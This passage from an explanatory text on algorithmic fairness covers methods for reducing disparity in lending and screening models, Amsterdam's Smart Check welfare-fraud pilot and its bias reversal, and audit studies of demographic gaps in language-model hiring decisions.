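Hedden, who defends the fairness of a calibrated algorithm, agrees with Green that the best response to an unjust result may be to change the tax code or the criminal justice system and leave the algorithm alone. But he thinks Green's perfect risk tool could be fair even in an unfair society, while Green thinks that calling it fair makes the society harder to change.

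Green overstates his case when he speaks of escaping the impossibility theorems. Supporting high-risk defendants makes wrong predictions less harmful, but equal error rates still conflict with predictive parity while base rates differ. Better schools and housing might eventually bring the base rates together, but judges have to decide cases now and still need to know whether the scores they use are too high for some groups.

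Green's programme also depends on political agreement that may not exist. He concedes that people dispute which inequalities are unjust, that his questions have no neutral answers, and that equality must be weighed against other values. He regards the lack of a precise plan as a strength, because reformers can choose whatever is achievable where they are. But the same freedom lets an official who wants to avoid reform answer no to both of Green's opening questions and go back to comparing error rates.

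Replacing a punishment with a benefit does not remove the need for a fair model either. The hospital programme described earlier gave extra care to people with high scores, the kind of supportive response Green recommends, yet its software still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

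## Methods for making a model's decisions fairer

A lender that wants fairer decisions can change the data, the training, the threshold or the choice of model. The label, meaning the outcome the model is trained to predict, deserves attention first because the other corrections depend on it. In the hospital data, replacing cost with a better label nearly doubled the Black share of top-ranked patients, whereas equalising error rates with cost as the label would only have equalised errors in predicting spending.

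### Changing the training data

The simplest change, deleting the protected characteristic, has unpredictable effects. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained models on US census records to predict who had a high income. The models predicted a high income more often for men than for women, and deleting sex from the inputs changed the gap only from 16.5 percentage points to 16.7. In models trained on Dutch census data to predict who had a prestigious job, deleting sex cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

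Reweighting keeps every record but changes how much each one counts in training. Each person gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The top line is the share of such people there would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom line is their actual share. In the loan example, each group makes up half of the 2,000 applicants, and 40% of all applicants would repay. If repayment had nothing to do with group, A's repayers would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the total. They are 25%, so each gets a weight of 20/25 = 0.8. (The example assumes that the lender knows every applicant's outcome.)

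| | Applicants | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 500 | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 400 |
| A, defaults | 500 | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 600 |
| B, repays | 300 | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 400 |
| B, defaults | 700 | 30% | 35% | 0.86 | 600 |

After reweighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 40%. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the rates differed. In the earlier example, recruiters hired 24% of the men and 15% of the women, although 30% of each group would have done the job well. Reweighting those records gives both groups a hiring rate of 19.5%, which is too low but correctly shows no difference between them. The lender's figures of 50% for A and 30% for B, however, are true repayment rates, so a model trained on the reweighted records will tend to underestimate A's rate and overestimate B's. Amsterdam used reweighting in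 its welfare-screening model, which the next section discusses.

Equal rates in the weighted training data do not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose a model trained on the weighted records approves 80% of creditworthy applicants and 20% of would-be defaulters in each group. The weights do not apply to real applicants, so if 50% of group A and 30% of group B are creditworthy, the model approves 50% of A and only 38% of B. It satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) reports that reweighting often left a substantial gap in approval rates in tests on four datasets.

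Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels themselves, using a ranking model to choose the most borderline cases. The number of labels to change in each group is the gap in rates multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by their sum, here 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 100. This might undo some of the recruiters' bias in hiring, but in lending it would mean recording 100 good borrowers as defaulters and 100 defaulters as good borrowers. If a learning algorithm cannot handle weights, a developer can duplicate some records and drop others instead. All these methods need the protected characteristic only during training, so the lender doesn't have to ask later applicants for it.

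Some developers go further and transform the inputs so that they reveal nothing about a person's group. The scores then have the same distribution in both groups. For example, the average score might be 40% in each group, even though 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias.

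### Training with a penalty

A developer can also build the fairness requirement into training. Agarwal and colleagues look for the model with the fewest errors among those whose disparity stays below a chosen limit c. They turn this into a game over the quantity

error rate + λ × (disparity − c),

where λ is a penalty that cannot be negative. In each round, a learning algorithm finds the model that makes the total as small as possible. A second algorithm then raises the penalty if the models so far exceed the limit and lowers it if they don't. With several groups or measures, each has its own penalty. The rounds stop when neither side can gain much by changing its choice. The final decision rule picks one of the models from these rounds at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different answers. A developer who dislikes this can try a range of fixed penalties and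 keep one model, though it may fit the limit less well.

For demographic parity, the penalty counts against approvals in one group and in favor of approvals in the other. Suppose the lender counts both kinds of mistake equally, so that it would normally approve anyone with a more than 50% chance of repaying. If each approval in A now adds a tenth of a mistake to the lender's total, and each approval in B subtracts a tenth, the thresholds become 55% for A and 45% for B.

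If the model does not have group membership as an input, it applies the penalty through inputs that correlate with membership. In a neighbourhood where 90% of applicants belong to A, the threshold becomes 54%, and in one where 90% belong to B, it becomes 46%. An applicant from B who lives in the first neighbourhood therefore faces a stricter standard than before, although the penalty was meant to help her group.

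The method can enforce demographic parity or equalized odds but not predictive parity or calibration, because the latter two compare people grouped by the model's predictions. It also gives weaker guarantees for small groups, whose rates are harder to estimate.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Threshold adjustment changes how the lender uses the score without changing the trained model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed how to do this with the least loss in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. One fixed threshold per group is generally enough if the lender only wants creditworthy applicants to have the same chance of approval in each group, which Hardt et al. call equal opportunity.

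Equalized odds is harder to achieve because a single threshold must produce both the right false negative rate and the right false positive rate. The solution usually involves a lottery. In the loan example, the lender has to raise B's false positive rate from 8.6% to 20%. It could refuse about 10 of the 300 people in B it would have approved and approve about 90 of the 700 it would have refused, choosing both groups at random. It would then approve 80 more defaulters and no more creditworthy applicants. With a detailed score, the lender needs to draw lots only among applicants whose scores fall between two thresholds.

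The lender has to make its decisions about B worse because it cannot improve those about A. In general, a rule that satisfies equalized odds can do no better than the score does for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the group to the lender, which can respond by collecting better data. They also prove that if the original score is nearly optimal, adjusting the thresholds afterwards is a nearly optimal way to satisfy equalized odds.

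The legal objection is that the lender must know each applicant's group and treat people differently because of it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) notes that explicit use of a protected characteristic can count as disparate treatment in US law, whereas disparate impact concerns neutral rules with unequal effects. European law can also be strict, even where groups really differ. Men have more car accidents than women, but in 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less.

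The moral objection is that two people with the same risk get different decisions because of their race or sex. Hardt and colleagues show that the fairness of this complaint cannot be judged from statistics alone. Suppose the most accurate score in one town combines an applicant's financial record with her race. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender drops race from the score. In another town, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which affects repayment and differs between racial groups. There, equalized odds requires the lender to adjust the score by race, which they call "corrective discrimination". They construct a case in which both towns have the same pattern of race, scores and repayment, so an auditor would have to know what the inputs mean to tell whether the same correction removes racial profiling or introduces a racial adjustment.

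Constrained training can apply different standards indirectly, as the neighbourhood example shows, so people who object to separate thresholds have reason to be wary of it too.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The lender's model in the loan example makes 200 mistakes in A and 120 in B. Another model could make as many mistakes in each group as the first while approving 450 people in A, of whom 375 repay, and 350 in B, of whom 265 repay. Its accuracy would still be 84%, but the gap in approval rates would be 10 percentage points instead of 20.

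Developers routinely come across such alternatives without noticing. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that developers already try different inputs, settings and ways of filling in missing data to improve accuracy. Recording each version's disparity as well takes little extra effort. An independent monitor of the online lender Upstart found models that had a smaller disparity and performed about as well as the original, though it did not explore every stage of development. Black and colleagues argue that US law should require firms to search in this way, a claim that a later section discusses.

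However, comparing selection rates can miss what a model relies on. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions, although gender influenced one and the other used facts such as income and tax history.

A firm might reply that no less discriminatory model can exist when base rates differ. Laufer and colleagues tested that defence mathematically. They measure a model's usefulness to the firm as

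U = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate,

where the true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants approved, and λ sets how much false positives matter. Let group 1 be the one with the higher base rate. They prove that a rule with equal selection rates and at least the same usefulness exists if and only if U is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. With λ = 1, the loan example gives U* = 1 − (1,000/1,200) × 0.2, or about 0.83. The lender approves 640 of the 800 people who would repay and 160 of the 1,200 who would default, so its U is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67. This is below U*, so a better rule with no disparity exists. It approves all 800 people who would repay and 200 people in B who would default, for 500 approvals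 in each group.

The lender could follow that rule only if it already knew who would repay. The theorem shows that a less discriminatory rule is mathematically possible, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that anyone can build one from the available inputs.

They also examined the defence that finding a less discriminatory rule is too hard. Finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The firm has to choose which kinds of applicant to approve so that their contributions to the disparity cancel out, which is like picking numbers from a list that add up to exactly zero. But a firm that knows the make-up of the population can use a fast method to get as close to the best answer as it likes. So a firm can cite the difficulty as an excuse for missing a tiny improvement, but not a large one.

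Someone suing a lender could use hindsight to propose a rule that approves exactly the people in the old records who repaid and everyone in the new records. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity on the new ones, but it would be useless for future applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a court can reasonably expect it to perform on future cases, which leaves room for judgement.

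The researchers trained 10,000 versions of each of several models by resampling the training data or changing the random starting point. They repeatedly drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between men and women on one set of data, and tested that version on another. The table gives the results for the Adult dataset, 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. Changes are relative to the average version.

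| Model and search | Change in gap (points) | Change in usefulness (points) | Chosen version had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, new starting point | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

All four reductions were statistically significant, but three were below 2 points. The search produced no significant improvement on German Credit, which has only 1,000 loan records and a small initial gap. Even on Adult, the search often did not select the version that did best on new data. A firm that rejected a fairer model may therefore have searched in good faith.

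In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) asked when a firm may stop searching for a model with a smaller gap between groups. After the firm has trained 99 models by the same random procedure, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the next one will have a smaller gap than all of them. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 5 points, so the expected gain is at most 0.05 points. The firm can stop when that gain is worth less than the cost of training another model. The paper's formal rule is more cautious because it has to hold even if the firm checks the results as it goes.

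When models were randomly retrained on public data about credit, employment and mortgages, the highest and lowest disparity often differed by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one improved the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, or $165 for some four million. A bank would probably see higher costs and less variation, because these models learned from samples of only 3,000 cases and banks may have millions. Random retraining is only one way to search for a fairer model, and the bank could gain more by collecting different inputs.

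### The cost in accuracy

Equalising error rates in the loan example adds 80 mistakes and lowers accuracy from 84% to 80%. Accuracy often falls less in practice. Agarwal and colleagues found that almost all the methods they tested could greatly reduce disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was on the Dutch census data. Their method, which trains the model under a fairness constraint, generally matched or beat the alternatives, while threshold adjustment sometimes made more errors at a similar disparity.

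Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that such comparisons were often unfair to threshold adjustment. Researchers typically required it to make error rates exactly equal but allowed other methods to leave some difference. The methods also started from different underlying models, so one could perform better simply because its model made better predictions. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each model meant to be fairer and reset its thresholds for maximum accuracy, to see how good its predictions were without the fairness constraint. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to reach different degrees of equality.

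Across 11,000 models and six datasets, this simple procedure matched or beat every other method Cruz and Hardt tested. The kind of constrained training Agarwal and colleagues proposed took about ten times as long as ordinary training. An overview, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), still describes constrained training as typically the best way to balance accuracy and fairness. Some newer results support this view. On the Adult data, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 83.3% accuracy for its own training penalty and 80.3% for threshold adjustment, with a gap in error rates of just over 2 points for both. A comparison on one dataset is weaker evidence than Cruz and Hardt's, particularly if the methods started from different predictors.

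A developer who works with tables of facts about people and is allowed to use the protected characteristic should probably start with an accurate model and set a separate threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and language models need other corrections, which a later section covers. Where the law forbids separate thresholds, Cruz and Hardt's result is of little direct help, and constrained training or a search among models becomes more attractive.

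The measured loss of accuracy from making a model fairer also depends on the labels used to test it. If recruiters passed over suitable women, a model that rates women fairly will disagree with the recruiters' records and appear less accurate. Some of the measured loss then comes from no longer copying the recruiters' mistakes.

### When the population changes

A correction that works on one population may fail on another. The thresholds that equalise error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, which differs from place to place. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) describes a test of income-prediction models trained on data from 80,000 people in California. The researchers set a limit on the disparity in error rates, then applied the models in 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. The disparity exceeded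 the limit in all 11 states, both with constrained training and with threshold adjustment.

The researchers' own method, designed to keep disparity stable as the mix of groups changes, came closest to the limit. An older method, Shifty, also aims to keep its fairness guarantees when the population changes. It reached low disparities in other tests, but its accuracy on the COMPAS data stayed close to 50%, about the same as a coin toss. A firm that buys a "fair" model built elsewhere should therefore measure the disparity again among its own applicants.

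### Equality by making a group worse off

Narrowing the gap in error rates between two groups can fail to help the group with the higher rates. In the earlier example of groups C and D, poor information about D gave its members error rates of 40%, compared with 10% in C. The lender cannot predict D any better with the information it has, but it can make the rates equal by reversing 37.5% of its decisions about C at random. It would then approve 300 of C's creditworthy applicants instead of 450, and 200 of its would-be defaulters instead of 50, as in D. This harms 150 creditworthy applicants in C and helps nobody in D, which philosophers call levelling down.

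Something similar has happened outside simulations. After a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce demographic differences in who saw certain adverts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences measured under the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities such as jobs. The settlement had not required Meta to maintain the total number of adverts shown.

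Levelling down is avoidable. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses combining equality between groups with a minimum for each group, so that none ends up worse off than it would have been without the fairness rule. Under that combined rule, the lender could not scramble its decisions about C and would have to accept unequal error rates until it learned more about the applicants in D.

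## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-screening model

Amsterdam used several of these methods in Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, consulted welfare recipients and outside experts, and then tried it on real applicants. The city also gave journalists the model's code and documents, so outsiders know far more about it than most other such models.

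Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019, the year a national scandal came to light. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes officials who wanted to show they had learned from such failures.

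Under the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

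### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which were a likely proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56.

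The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so its labels were selective. The labels recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted its staff had judged subjectively. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by Lighthouse Reports, one of the three news organisations, found that over 50% of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

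A model trained on such records will tend to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. Suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation, but only 7% of ordinary applications do. Suppose also that cases deserving investigation look the same in both groups, and that the remaining cases do too. The model's odds would then have to be multiplied by 7/93 to give the correct odds for an ordinary applicant. A score of 0.56, or odds of 56 to 44, would correspond to a real chance of about 9%.

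### Four verdicts on the first model

In 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A "positive" here is a flag, which is bad for the applicant.

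| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate: flagged, among those who did not need investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate: did not need investigation, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The model violated demographic parity because it flagged more than half of non-Dutch applicants but only a third of Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant would point to the false positive rate, where the relative gap is largest. The false discovery rate, however, was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. As a share of all applicants in each group, the model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch than Dutch applicants, but by a smaller margin.

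The table also implies base rates. Dividing 17.7% by 43.9% shows that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data did not need investigation, so 60% did. The same calculation gives 47% for Dutch applicants. A defender of the model could say it flagged non-Dutch applicants more often because more of them had made errors. But the base rates depend on the judgement of city staff, who may have been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants. Such high base rates also suggest that the data resembled the past investigations much more than ordinary applications.

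The city chose to equalise the last measure, the wrongly flagged share of each group. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The chosen measure is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city needs to investigate only the people the model flags. For the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged applicants had applications that were in order.

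The choice matches the decision tree in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022). For a punitive model whose developers are concerned about everyone in a group, the tree leads to false positives divided by group size. But an earlier branch leads developers who don't trust their labels to counterfactual fairness instead. The handbook assumes that most labels are trustworthy. Amsterdam had reason to doubt its own labels, but counterfactual fairness would have required a causal model that was hard to justify.

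The city's measure can also be equal for two groups when honest people in one are wrongly flagged more often. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group in these data, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. A larger share of non-Dutch applicants had recorded errors, so the same share of wrong flags would have been spread over proportionally fewer honest people.

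### The correction

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. It gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

The city had run the same bias test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

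The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap too. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

The impossibility theorems show only that the disparities cannot all disappear together. Several can still shrink at once, as they could have if better information had let the city halve the first model's wrong flags in both groups without losing any correct ones. The theorems therefore do not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

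| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | Half as many wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |

All four gaps become smaller. Reweighting adds no new information, so a trade-off was more likely in Amsterdam. Even with a trade-off, some gaps can shrink together. For example, if a model drops only its least certain flags against non-Dutch applicants, the two groups' flag rates and false positive rates move closer together, while their false discovery rates move apart.

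### The live pilot

The city tried the corrected model on real applications between April and August 2023. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. The city informed applicants about the model on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. For each flagged application, an employee went through a six-question checklist before deciding whether to pass it to an investigator. Another employee made the final decision on benefits.

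The bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations also increased, although the model's main purpose was to reduce them.

Accounts conflict on how well Smart Check worked. Lighthouse Reports found that investigators were barely more likely to find a faulty application than under the old process. But the city's final evaluation, as summarised on its research site openresearch.amsterdam, concluded that the model seemed to perform better and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Claims about whether it outperformed the caseworkers therefore rely on comparisons with an earlier period.

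### Why the bias may have reversed

Lighthouse Reports attributes the rise in investigations to a threshold that was too low, which is consistent with the mismatch between the training data and ordinary applications. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain, because the mismatch by itself should have had the opposite effect. If a model wrongly flags the same share of all applicants in each group, in data where a larger share of non-Dutch applicants have errors, then it wrongly flags honest non-Dutch applicants at a higher rate than honest Dutch ones. Most ordinary applicants are honest, so the model should wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants more often when the city uses it on ordinary applications.

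The correction may have overshot. The city chose the weights to remove a gap among earlier applicants, and the 2023 applicants may have differed from them. But the weights adjusted for nationality, not sex, so if they caused the change from bias against men to bias against women, they did so as a side effect.

The labels may also have affected the measurement. A flag counted as wrong only when city staff found no reason to investigate further. If staff were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, they would have recorded more of the flags against those applicants as correct, and the model would have seemed biased against Dutch applicants. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) raises the same concern about training labels.

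Some of the reversal could be chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. A longer pilot would have helped settle this, and the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

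The data that the journalists obtained are not enough for anyone outside the city to choose between these explanations. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for each group. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, so they do not show how the model treated, for example, women with a migration background.

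### The critics and the decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". The city council agreed the following April. Çapkurt, vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, objects that nobody can do that, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. She has a point, particularly since the city returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, makes the same objection. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

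The city's data protection officer, the personal data commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. But in March 2022, before the first bias results, the Participation Council told the city to stop. The council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, objected to inputs such as year of birth, to the use of so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

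The city removed age and several other inputs in response. Better results could also have weakened the objection about personal data, because a model that sharply reduced investigations would have given applicants some privacy in return. One council member, Anke van der Vliet, recalls that they wanted to know whether the model worked for or against them. But the city would still have scored every applicant, and greater accuracy would not have given the public more control. Elected city councillors only heard about the pilot in the month it was due to start.

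De Koning doubts that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. A survey described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* suggests he may be right about welfare recipients more generally. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition. Van der Vliet did not prefer the caseworkers' judgement either, and says her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of applicants.

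Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project for two main reasons. He argued that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify its risks, an objection that a successful pilot could have answered. He also argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment. He had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The city could test some of these combinations, but with 1,582 applications the smallest groups would contain too few people for reliable figures.

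He also doubted that a government should judge citizens by predictions based on past behaviour, an objection that no bias test could resolve. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a model could still overlook some groups more than others, as the American hospital software did, but people it wrongly flagged might only receive an unnecessary letter.

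## Language models that screen people

Amsterdam's model learned to predict a single label from 3,400 past investigations, but a large language model, the general-purpose system behind chatbots, can rate job applications without using the employer's hiring records. The employer describes the job in a prompt (instructions in ordinary language) and asks for a score, a ranking or a yes or no. The model reads the whole résumé, including the applicant's name, hobbies and choice of words. Applicants have already sued one maker of AI screening software, in a case covered in a later section.

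Many of the corrections described earlier don't fit this arrangement. The employer has no labels to replace or reweight, and if it rents the model over the internet, it usually can't retrain it. Bias can also enter at more points. In pretraining, developers create a base model by training it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and it picks up whatever associations between names and occupations the text contains. In post-training, they teach the base model to follow instructions and to answer in ways they approve of, which can weaken some associations and create others. The wording of the prompt then affects which associations influence the rating.

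### Identical applications under different names

Economists developed the usual test for hiring discrimination to study human employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. If applications differ only in the name, a systematic difference in the response must come from the name. Researchers can now run the same test on a language model tens of thousands of times.

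In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way. They made four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. Those in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should advance to a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model for race, and a similar procedure gave 48,048 for gender.

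Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the gap. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) was yes for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. In the table, positive gaps are in favour of White or male candidates, negative gaps are in favour of Black or female candidates, and "n.s." marks gaps not statistically significant at the 5% level. The callback rate comes from the race test.

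| Model | Callback rate | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
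| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White or male candidates. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates and four showed no significant racial gap. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

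Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large US firms, in which human recruiters favoured White names by 1.6 percentage points within the same employer. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model with a larger gap in favour of Black names. However, comparing gaps in percentage points can mislead when overall callback rates differ. The 3.2-point gap in the 2004 study meant 50% more callbacks for White names because employers rarely called anyone back, while Llama's 3.0-point gap meant only about 7% more for Black names.

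Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the bias, then moved models toward neutrality as developers improved their post-training methods. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates. The evidence for the reversal also comes from a single model from 2023. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from the same period, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found them on average 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man.

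Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. These split almost evenly, with 1,382 favouring the White candidate and 1,421 the Black one. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs. If not, many applicants gained or lost an interview because of their name.

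### What post-training changes

Base models let researchers separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's sex, race and disability outright instead of hinting at them with a name. Among otherwise identical candidates, post-trained models chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. In past experiments, human employers slightly favoured women but gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

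Wang and colleagues were able to compare ten of the models with their base versions. Their figures imply that post-training raised the advantage for women from about 3% to 13% and the penalty for disability from about 3% to 8%. But the base models also barely responded to qualifications, and post-training made every qualification count several times as much, so the demographic effects grew along with the models' ability to tell candidates apart.

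The effect on disabled candidates may come from the examples used in post-training. Wang and colleagues examined the safety-related examples for Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Disability came up almost as often as race or gender, but 40% fewer examples argued for equal treatment of disabled people than of racial groups.

Developers may also have neglected age. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models with their base versions and found that post-training made them 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45, relative to those under 35. The shift appeared in eight of the ten models. In Olmo, it arose during training on example answers, the same stage that most improved the model's ability to pick candidates by their qualifications.

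### Different questions, different gaps

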